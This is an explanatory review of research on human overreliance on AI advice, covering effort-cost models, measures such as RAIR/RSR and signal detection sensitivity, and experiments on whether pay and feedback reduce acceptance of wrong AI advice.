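# Do accuracy incentives and extra deliberation time reduce overreliance on AI advice?

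## What overreliance is and why people accept wrong advice

Many people now get advice from artificial intelligence (AI) and decide what to do with it. For example, a search engine shows an AI-written summary above its results, or hospital software suggests a rating for a scan that a radiologist must sign. Psychologists studied the same arrangement between humans, called a judge-advisor system, in which one person hears an advisor and then commits to an answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes how researchers applied it to people and machines.

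The advice may be right or wrong, and the person may accept or reject it, so each decision ends in one of four ways. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results, but Raees and Papangelis point out that this person is merely complying and will also accept the system's mistakes. They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

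An experiment with an AI that was right on 75% of trials, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), gives an idea of the proportions. Participants overrode the advice on 30.5% of trials. Right advice made up 20.8 of those percentage points and wrong advice 9.7. Subtraction gives the other two outcomes:

| | Advice right (75% of trials) | Advice wrong (25% of trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 54.2% (appropriate) | 15.3% (overreliance) |
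| Person rejects | 20.8% (underreliance) | 9.7% (appropriate) |

Underreliance occurred on more trials than overreliance because only 25% of the advice was wrong. People accepted wrong advice about 61% of the time but rejected right advice only about 28% of the time. They would have been right on 75% of trials if they had accepted all the advice, but they were right on 63.9% at most. A remedy that only made them more suspicious could reduce how often they accepted wrong advice and still leave them with fewer right answers.

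People can overrely on AI even for everyday questions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text contains little about such details, and the language model used got nearly all of them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In a study of 812 people, those who worked alone with no money at stake got 28% of the questions right, while those who could ask the AI got 10% right and were, on average, more than twice as confident.

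In other settings, checking the AI's output is the person's job. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring, explains that European data-protection law requires human oversight when AI helps select job applicants, unless the applicants waive it. A recruiter who approves the AI's recommendations without looking at the data has not met that requirement. Radiologists are in a similar position. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the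 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers set the error rate themselves, so the result shows how radiologists respond to bad advice but not how often a working product would mislead them.

Researchers often attribute such errors to automation bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own checking. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition appears in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, from commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. Overreliance on advice is a commission error. Automation bias is only one possible cause of it, since a person may also check carefully, fail to find the mistake and accept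 the wrong answer. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, instead use the term for the tendency to over-rely itself, not for a cause of it.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) further distinguish weak and strong forms of automation bias in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know of the evidence but follow the system anyway. The two main explanations of overreliance mostly concern the weak form, namely why people don't look at the evidence.

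### Trusting the AI by habit

One explanation comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on shortcuts, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. Shortcuts work well enough for most daily decisions, so people seldom switch to System 2. The theory has critics, and Shaw and Nave (2026) build on it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* but concede that the division is simplistic.

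Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the theory to AI advice. They argue that people form and apply a general rule about whether and when to follow the AI, and rarely assess each recommendation individually. Designers had assumed that people would study the explanation that came with each recommendation and spot the faulty ones. An explanation may even increase overreliance, because people can take its mere presence as a sign of competence without weighing its content.

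Marcoccia and colleagues note that following AI advice is usually rational, which is why they looked for questions that the AI would get wrong. People go wrong in the occasional case where the advice is bad and nothing prompts them to pause.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny, which they contrast with handing a defined task to a tool such as a calculator. In their first experiment, people solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. People lower in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, showed more cognitive surrender.

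These results show that final answers followed the AI, but they are weaker evidence about why, since people who had decided that checking was too much trouble would produce the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that changing how the interface presented advice affected how often people accepted it, but detected no improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. This finding fits the habit explanation more closely, because it is roughly what one would expect if people settle on an overall level of acceptance and do not examine each case.

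### Judging that checking is not worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, dispute that overreliance is an inevitable feature of human thinking. People rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss, so they can evidently scrutinise advice when it matters to them. On this view, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, often without being aware of it. Engaging can mean doing the task alone or verifying the AI's answer, and in many experiments the two take about the same effort. For instance, checking an AI's explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much reading as answering the question, so some people skip the check.

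In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) modeled a simple version of this choice mathematically. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) developed it into an account of overreliance in *When Thinking Pays Off* and used that account to design a bonus for independent work. In the model, a person either accepts the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or ignores it and works out the case alone.

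Let *g* be the reward for a right final answer, *b* the penalty for a wrong one, and *e* the cost of the effort, in the same money. The payoffs are:

| Choice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | g | −b |
| Work it out alone | g − e | −b − e |

Now let *a* be the chance that the AI is right and *h* the chance that the person would be right alone. Accepting pays, on average,

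a × g − (1 − a) × b, which equals a(g + b) − b.

Working it out pays, on average,

h × g − (1 − h) × b − e, which equals h(g + b) − b − e.

A person who wants the higher average payoff accepts when

a(g + b) − b ≥ h(g + b) − b − e.

The −b appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by (g + b) leaves the rule:

**a ≥ h − e/(g + b)**

If the person didn't mind effort, they would accept only an AI at least as accurate as they are. Because they want to avoid effort, they will accept a less accurate one, and the last term gives how much less accurate it can be.

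In the plain version of their experiment, Holstein and colleagues paid 6p for each right answer, with no penalty for wrong ones. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone and would give up 1p to avoid the effort of working a case out. The threshold for accepting the AI's answers is then 0.80 − 1/6, or about 63%, so an AI that is right 65% of the time is above it. Accepting its answers earns 3.9p a case on average, while working alone earns 4.8p, or 3.8p after subtracting 1p for effort. The person gains 0.1p a case by accepting, and accuracy drops from 80% to 65%. With a reward of 24p, the threshold rises to 0.80 − 1/24, or about 76%. Accepting the same AI's answers now earns 15.6p, compared with 18.2p for working alone after subtracting the effort, so the person does the work.

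| Reward for a right answer | Accuracy given up to save effort | Least accurate AI the person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 6p | 16.7 points | 63.3% |
| 12p | 8.3 points | 71.7% |
| 24p | 4.2 points | 75.8% |
| 48p | 2.1 points | 77.9% |

Doubling the reward halves the gap, but no number of doublings closes it. Halving the effort has the same effect as doubling the reward. At 6p a case, cutting *e* from 1p to ½p also moves the threshold to 71.7%. Penalties count like rewards, so 6p for a right answer with an 18p fine for a wrong one gives the same 76% threshold as a 24p reward.

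Holstein and colleagues conclude that overreliance can arise "even under perfect information". They use the word to mean accepting the advice of an AI that is less likely to be right than oneself, which is slightly different from accepting a wrong answer but can lead to more of them. In the 6p example, the person gets 35 of every hundred cases wrong, compared with 20 when working alone, although nobody has made an error of reasoning. The loss falls on whoever needed the right answers, such as an employer or a patient, if the person's pay does not reflect the harm a mistake does to them.

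The formula uses the effort a person expects, and people judge this badly. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group to predict how long small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, would take with and without AI. Another group did the tasks. The first group predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds, but it saved only 7.5 and made people slower on the easiest versions. People also expected working alone to take more mental effort than it did. The study was about choosing to use AI and did not measure overreliance, but overestimating effort would also lower the threshold here. If 1p of effort feels like 1.5p in advance, the threshold falls from 63% to 55%.

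The model leaves out a good deal. Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally accurate on every case and has no easier way to check the advice than starting from scratch. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that real people have biases and differing attitudes to risk, and that effort is hard to observe. This last difficulty is serious because a large enough guess at *e* could explain almost any amount of acceptance after the fact. The best way to test the model is therefore to change the pay or the effort required and see whether people's behavior changes as predicted.

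### When people misjudge the AI

The rule also assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 60% of the time, but the person believes the AI is right 90% of the time. Raising the reward never lifts the threshold above the person's own 80%, so the person accepts the AI's advice whether the reward is 6p, 24p or £24. Higher pay gives people a stronger reason to choose the answer they think is more accurate, but it cannot by itself correct a mistaken belief about which answer that is. People who underrate their own ability have the same problem.

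People easily form mistaken beliefs of this kind. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions in science, logic and probability with AI assistants that argued for predetermined answers. When nobody told participants whether their answers were correct, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. When participants got feedback after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. Reliance tended to start high and fell only once people saw evidence of errors. In the model, feedback changes what people believe about *a*, while pay changes *g*, so an experiment that introduces both together cannot separate their effects.

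### What each explanation predicts

The effort model predicts that higher rewards for accuracy will reduce overreliance, with diminishing returns, and only for some AIs. In the worked example, raising the reward from 6p to 24p changes the decision if the person believes the AI's accuracy is between 63% and 76%. Below that range they were already working alone, and above it they still accept the AI's advice. The habit explanation is less specific, predicting that rewards will help if they prompt System 2 thinking. Shaw and Nave predicted that rewards combined with feedback would do this. But a reward for accuracy has no effect on cases the person never stops to consider.

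Shaw and Nave expected **time pressure** to suppress System 2 and so increase reliance on the AI. Extra time does not necessarily reduce reliance, though, because it only makes deliberation possible, and a person with a settled habit may answer just as quickly as before. In the effort model, extra time helps only where a shortage of time was part of what discouraged people from thinking. Holstein and colleagues created such a shortage on purpose by allowing five minutes for thirty images, so time spent on one image was lost to the others. Where people can leave as soon as they finish, a longer limit does not reduce the time and effort that thinking takes.

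If people accept wrong advice out of habit, the most direct remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues expected this to help when the AI was wrong, whether the interface made people wait for the advice, ask for it or answer before seeing it. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the same features as changes in the effort required, which implies that the three designs should not work equally well. People who have to work out an answer first have spent the effort *e* whatever they do next, so they should accept the advice only if they believe the AI is at least as accurate as they are. (This fails if they type in a guess to get past the screen.) A button that reveals the advice adds only a click to the effort of accepting it. A thirty-second wait takes time but leaves the thinking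 still to do, so the effort model gives little reason to expect much from it unless people start on the problem while they wait.

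## Measuring overreliance before and after a remedy

Researchers can measure overreliance in at least three ways. Agreement with wrong advice is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Switching is the share of initially correct answers that people change to the AI's answer after seeing wrong advice. Accuracy loss is how much less accurate people with advice are than unaided people on the same cases.

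These measures can give different results even on simple data. In the invented example below, people answer 20 yes-or-no questions on each of three subjects, first alone and then with advice from an AI that is always wrong. Anyone whose first answer matches the AI's keeps it.

| Subject | Right alone | Switched to wrong | Wrong at the end | Agreement | Switching | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
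| Hard | 4 | 1 | 17 | 85% | 25% | 5 points |
| Medium | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Easy | 18 | 7 | 9 | 45% | 39% | 35 points |

Agreement is highest in the hard subject, but 16 of the 17 wrong answers there are mistakes that people had already made without the AI. Switching is highest in the medium subject, where people gave up half of their right answers. Accuracy loss is highest in the easy subject, because people had more right answers to lose. Accuracy loss is usually the most useful of the three measures for choosing a remedy, because it shows how much accuracy people would regain by ignoring the AI, but fewer studies report it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a rate of overreliance, but only about five compared accuracy with and without advice.

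Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found this kind of disagreement in real data. They took questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini had little confidence and showed people its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. When the model's own answer was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, which looks like heavy overreliance. Yet they got 24.6% of these questions right, compared with 19.3% for people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy did not fall partly because the second suggestion was sometimes right, and partly because the questions were so hard that people working alone seldom got them right. The average may still hide harm on some questions. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, most people were right when working alone and most were wrong after seeing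 two wrong suggestions, although with only a few answers per question, some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

Studies also use different names for the same outcome. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, gets correct advice and adopts it. Raees and Papangelis list three schemes that label this "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance". If the person and the AI are both wrong from the start and the person keeps the answer, one scheme counts this as overreliance and another leaves it out. Two overreliance rates are therefore comparable only if both studies counted the same outcomes as overreliance.

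### Two ratios for changes of mind

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out cases where the person already held the AI's answer, because nobody can tell whether that person relied on the AI. They keep the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right, and calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of times people switched from a wrong answer to right advice, divided by the number of times they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
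- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the number of times people kept a right answer against wrong advice, divided by the number of times they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. RSR is one minus the switching measure, so the easy subject above has an RSR of 11/18, or 61%. Both ratios are needed because a person who never switches has an RSR of 1 but a RAIR of 0. If a remedy raises RSR and lowers RAIR, it has reduced overreliance and increased underreliance.

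Schemmer and colleagues measured both ratios in a study of 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their answers. When people saw only the verdict, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 39%, while RSR was 69%, which was not a significant change. The highlighting thus reduced underreliance but had no detectable effect on overreliance. An overall accuracy score would not have shown which of the two had changed.

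Both ratios require an answer from before the advice, so researchers have to use an answer-first design, which is also a proposed remedy for overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may reduce overreliance and may also anchor people to their first answer, which could explain the low RAIR they measured. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined collected answers this way. Much of the evidence on reliance therefore comes from people who had already committed to an answer, and who may overrely less than people who see the advice immediately.

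### Better discrimination or blanket distrust

A remedy may help people tell right advice from wrong, or it may just make them suspicious of all advice. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these effects. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to the decision to accept advice. The hit rate is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Each rate is then converted to a z-score, its position on a normal curve in standard deviations (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1). Two numbers follow:

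sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A person with zero sensitivity accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Negative bias means a readiness to say yes to advice, and positive bias means a reluctance. Here are two invented remedies for the same starting behaviour, with accuracy worked out for yes-or-no questions and an AI that is right 80% of the time:

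| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Sensitivity | Bias | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80.0% |
| Stern warning | 78% | 40% | 1.03 | −0.26 | 74.4% |
| Better checking | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 84.0% |

Both remedies cut acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points, but one lowers accuracy and the other raises it. The warning may even look as if it improved people's judgement, because acceptance of wrong advice fell by 20 points and acceptance of right advice by only 12. Sensitivity did not change, though. The same shift in willingness moves a rate of 90% by fewer points than a rate of 60%. (This depends on the theory's assumption that the evidence for right and for wrong advice follows normal curves of equal width, which real data may not satisfy.)

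Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a sensitivity of roughly 0.4 and a strong reluctance to switch. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also took too little advice, so more suspicion would not have helped them.

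The theory applies to any yes-or-no judgement, so readers have to check what "yes" means in a given study. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested 290 people on whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone and others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations said "yes" on weaker evidence than those working alone. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this shift, which matters where a false accusation is worse than a missed culprit. Because "yes" meant that the theme was present, the shift does not measure how readily people accepted the advice.

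Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. In several experiments, people did better with the AI than alone but worse than the AI by itself, which suggests that they should have followed it more, yet most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and picks whichever is more likely to be right. They divide the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. Their objection is reasonable because zero overreliance is not always a sensible target. Someone who is right 60% of the time, and who cannot spot the errors of an AI that is right 95% of the time, does best by accepting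 all of its advice, including the wrong advice.

### The net effect on accuracy

A remedy saves some right answers and costs others. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the fall in acceptance of wrong advice and *c* the fall in acceptance of right advice. Let *h* be the chance that a person who rejects wrong advice then answers correctly. (In the effort model *h* was a person's accuracy across all cases, whereas here it covers only cases where the AI is wrong.)

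Wrong advice makes up 1 − *a* of the cases. People now reject an extra *w* of it, and a fraction *h* of those rejections become right answers, so the gain is (1 − *a*) × *w* × *h*. Right advice makes up *a* of the cases, and each extra rejection loses a right answer, so the cost is *a* × *c*. Altogether:

**change in accuracy = (1 − a) × w × h − a × c**

On a yes-or-no question, *h* is 1 because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and a remedy cuts acceptance of wrong advice by 15 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by 5. Rejecting more wrong advice adds 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, to accuracy, while rejecting more right advice subtracts 0.80 × 0.05, or 4 points. Accuracy therefore falls by one point, even though overreliance falls three times as much as underreliance rises.

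If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same 15-point fall in acceptance of wrong advice raises overall accuracy by only 0.75 points. The remedy then improves accuracy only if acceptance of right advice falls by less than about 0.8 points. The table gives this limit for other levels of AI accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Largest affordable fall in acceptance of right advice, h = 1 | Same, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
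| 50% | 15.0 points | 7.5 points |
| 80% | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 90% | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 95% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 99% | 0.15 points | 0.08 points |

Changes this small are hard to detect. If people normally accept 90% of right advice, a researcher needs more than 20,000 independent answers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop of 0.8 percentage points. A small study that finds "no significant drop" in acceptance of right advice therefore does not show that the remedy is harmless.

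When a question has many possible answers, *h* can be low. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who rejected the suggestions when the model was wrong were right only 28.9% of the time. At that rate, if the AI is right 80% of the time, a 15-percentage-point fall in acceptance of wrong advice would add less than one right answer per hundred cases. People who reject advice only because of the remedy may do even worse, if those who would have rejected it anyway were the ones who knew the answer.

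When people cannot tell an AI's right advice from its wrong advice on yes-or-no questions, trusting it less makes them less accurate if the AI is right more than half the time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that these people's expected accuracy is (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *A*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *A* is the share of advice they accept. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accepting all the advice gives an expected accuracy of 70%, and accepting a random 70% of it gives 58%. Each ten-point drop in the share accepted lowers expected accuracy by four points.

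The formula counts all mistakes as equally serious and leaves out the time a remedy takes. It also leaves out that a remedy may help people who would have rejected the wrong advice anyway to think harder and answer better.

### What a sound test needs

Few experiments meet all five of these conditions, but a reader can use them to judge how much weight a result deserves.

1. An unaided control group that works on the same cases. Without it, nobody can separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the questions. The best arrangement assigns people at random to work alone, with plain advice, or with advice and the remedy.

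2. Enough wrong-advice cases per person. Someone who accepts wrong advice half the time will, over four such cases, accept all or none of them one time in eight. Sensitivity then has no finite value, because 0% and 100% have no z-score. Luck can also pass for skill. Schoeffer and colleagues take ten yes-or-no cases, with an AI that is right on seven, and a person who follows it on seven cases picked at random. That person beats the AI 18.3% of the time.

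3. People, not answers, as the unit of analysis. One person's answers resemble each other, so a thousand answers from 50 people carry much less information than a thousand answers from a thousand people. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, they are worth about 208 independent answers (1,000 divided by 1 + 19 × 0.2). Researchers can calculate a rate for each person and compare those, as Berger and colleagues did where the data allowed, or use a statistical model that allows for differences between people.

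4. Preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. A researcher with several measures of overreliance could otherwise report whichever one improved. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recalls a large project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects. Early findings about reliance can fade too. In a pretest, Schemmer and colleagues saw signs that explanations lowered RSR, but the larger experiment did not confirm them.

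5. A realistic AI error rate. The AI should be wrong about as often as it is in actual use, and on the same kinds of case.

### Why laboratory error rates limit the conclusions

Researchers need many cases of wrong advice to measure overreliance, but they also need the AI's error rate to be realistic. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a person must work through about 200 cases to see ten errors. Researchers therefore usually raise the error rate or choose tasks that the AI does badly. The AI was wrong on 25% of trials in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, on 30% of the later mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and on nearly all of Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half.

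Results at error rates like these are a poor guide to whether a remedy would raise accuracy with a better AI. On yes-or-no questions, the remedy that cuts acceptance of wrong advice by 15 points and of right advice by 5 raises accuracy by 5 points when the AI is wrong half the time. It leaves accuracy unchanged at an error rate of 25% and lowers it by 4 points at an error rate of 5%, even though people behave identically in all three cases.

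In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw only the AI's verdict finished with 54% of answers right, slightly better than the AI's 50% on the chosen reviews. If they had kept the same unaided accuracy and the same two ratios on an ordinary mix of reviews, where the AI was right 86% of the time, they and the AI would both have been right from the start on about 48% of reviews. Switching to right advice would have added 11 points and resisting wrong advice another 6, for a total of about 65%. They would have scored 21 points higher by accepting every verdict.

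People would probably behave differently if the AI's accuracy changed, however. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people soon over-relied on highly accurate automation and under-relied on less accurate automation. A laboratory AI that errs often may make people warier than an accurate one would. Rare errors may also be harder to notice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes people searching images for a target, which they missed more often the rarer it was. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one. Image search is only an analogy for checking advice, but it suggests that a remedy that works when half the advice is wrong may work less well when only one answer in fifty is wrong.

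An accurate AI may also fail mainly on cases that people find hard, in which case *h* is low and even correctly rejecting its advice seldom helps. On the low-confidence questions that Xu and colleagues studied, unaided people were right 43.5% of the time where the model was right but only 19.3% where it was wrong. Across their main set of questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and only 8.9% of the questions were ones that it got wrong and most unaided people got right. Xu and colleagues dropped another set of factual questions from their tests of combining human and AI answers because the model got 98.3% right, which left too little room for improvement. Excluding such tasks makes sense for research, but it means that experiments overrepresent tasks where human correction can improve the result.

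Someone choosing a remedy can partly correct for this by taking *w*, *c* and *h* from an experiment and putting their own system's accuracy into the formula. The correction cannot show how those three numbers would change once errors became rare. To measure that change, researchers need to run the test at the real error rate, with very long sessions or very many people. If 400 people each receive one piece of wrong advice, the average acceptance rate is accurate to within about five percentage points, although a single case reveals almost nothing about any one person.

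## Paying people for correct answers

Researchers studied accuracy incentives long before AI advice became common. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth for the finding that rewards generally make people put more effort and care into a task. But more effort does not always produce better answers.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of unusually large rewards for correct answers. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that often lead people to ignore how common something is in general (base-rate neglect), let a number they have just seen sway an estimate (anchoring), fail to think through each possible case (failure of contingent thinking), or give the first answer that comes to mind (intuitive reasoning). The rewards were nothing, ordinary laboratory pay, or very high pay worth more than a month's income.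 With very high pay, students took 40% longer but did only slightly better or no better. Most of the improvement came from relying less on intuition, and none of the four biases came close to disappearing.

In the effort model's 6p example, a person gives up 16.7 points of accuracy to save effort, and a reward 100 times larger would reduce that loss to about 0.2 points. If people made these mistakes only to save effort, very high pay should have removed nearly all of them. The students evidently tried harder but still could not see what they were doing wrong. Pay should therefore reduce overreliance mainly where a person who tries harder can find the AI's mistake.

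### Mazes and film questions

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested higher pay on a task where people could find the AI's mistakes with effort. They gave 114 people large mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of the exits. Each person did half the mazes for 1 cent per right answer and half for 50 cents. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, and it was lower at 50 cents. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95% credible interval of 0.41 to 1.46. These figures appear to be in log odds. If so, someone who accepted 60% of wrong suggestions at 1 cent would accept about 37% at 50 cents.

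Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake without solving the maze. Drawing the route reduced overreliance by 2.47 on the same scale, far more than multiplying the pay by fifty did. If designers can make an AI's mistakes that easy to spot, doing so may reduce overreliance more than a bonus would.

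The result is limited because each person saw only about four wrong suggestions, two at each rate of pay. Everyone also worked at both rates, so some may have saved their effort for the 50-cent mazes. An employer who pays a single rate might therefore see a smaller effect. The hypotheses covered only wrong suggestions, which leaves open whether the bonus also made people reject more correct ones.

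In 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues used their film questions to test the effect of pay in three larger studies, with 2,508 people in total. Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The researchers explained these rules once at the start of Study 2, but repeated them beside every question in Studies 3 and 4. People had to ask for the AI's advice in Studies 2 and 3, but in Study 4 it appeared automatically. The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly.

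| | Alone, no money | Alone, ±10 cents | With AI, no money | With AI, ±10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 27.6% | 33.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Study 3 | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Study 4 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |

Money helped people with AI advice in all three studies, but they remained far less accurate than people working alone. It closed less than a tenth of the gap in Study 2 and a little over a third in Studies 3 and 4. (One summary sentence in the paper says that money helped when advice was unavailable, but the figures for Study 4 show the reverse.)

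The gain probably came from people relying less on the AI. In Study 2, people offered money asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those not offered money. In Study 3, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. It is less likely that people tried harder to remember the films, because payment did not help those working alone in Studies 3 and 4. Some people may have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

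Even so, people with AI advice in Study 4 got 14.3% of questions right, declined 7.1% and got the remaining 78.6% wrong. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of 39 cents over six questions, compared with 4 cents for people working alone. Declining every question would have avoided any loss.

Their confidence helps to explain why they didn't. Because the gain and the loss were equal, answering paid off on average only for people with a better than even chance of being right. In Study 2, people with AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, hardly lower than the 75.9 of those with no money at stake, but they were right only 17.3% of the time. If they believed their own ratings, answering seemed worth the risk. The effort model predicts this limit for people who misjudge the AI.

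The accuracy gain appeared in three tests with separate participants, so it has been repeated more than most results on pay. But all three tests came from the same team and used the same six questions, and the analysis of right answers was exploratory. The data did not support the preregistered prediction that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know". Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the studies cannot show whether money would make people reject good advice.

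### Pay combined with feedback

Shaw and Nave tested rewards with an AI that was right about half the time. In each of their three experiments, people solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems all have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

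Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o before typing their answer to each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short justification. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

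Of the 450 participants in the third experiment, 238 received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 received neither the rewards nor the feedback. Everyone did one problem without the chatbot, at a random point in the sequence.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
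| Right answers when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice after asking | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice after asking | 80.0% | 57.7% |

The second and third rows include problems where people never asked the chatbot, but the last two rows cover only problems where they did.

People who received pay and feedback followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often, so they did not simply become more suspicious of all advice. The averages correspond to a rise in signal detection sensitivity (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) from about 0.3 to about 1.2, with little change in overall willingness to follow advice. These figures are approximate because people chose when to ask for advice.

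Pay and feedback look less helpful when measured by accuracy loss. Without them, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 points compared with having no chatbot. With them, it lowered accuracy by 18.7 points. The increase could be due to chance, since the standard error is about five points, but the loss did not shrink noticeably. Pay and feedback improved people's own reasoning, so a wrong chatbot had more right answers to spoil. Across all the problems with a chatbot, people given pay and feedback got 63.3% right, about the same as the 64.2% they got without one.

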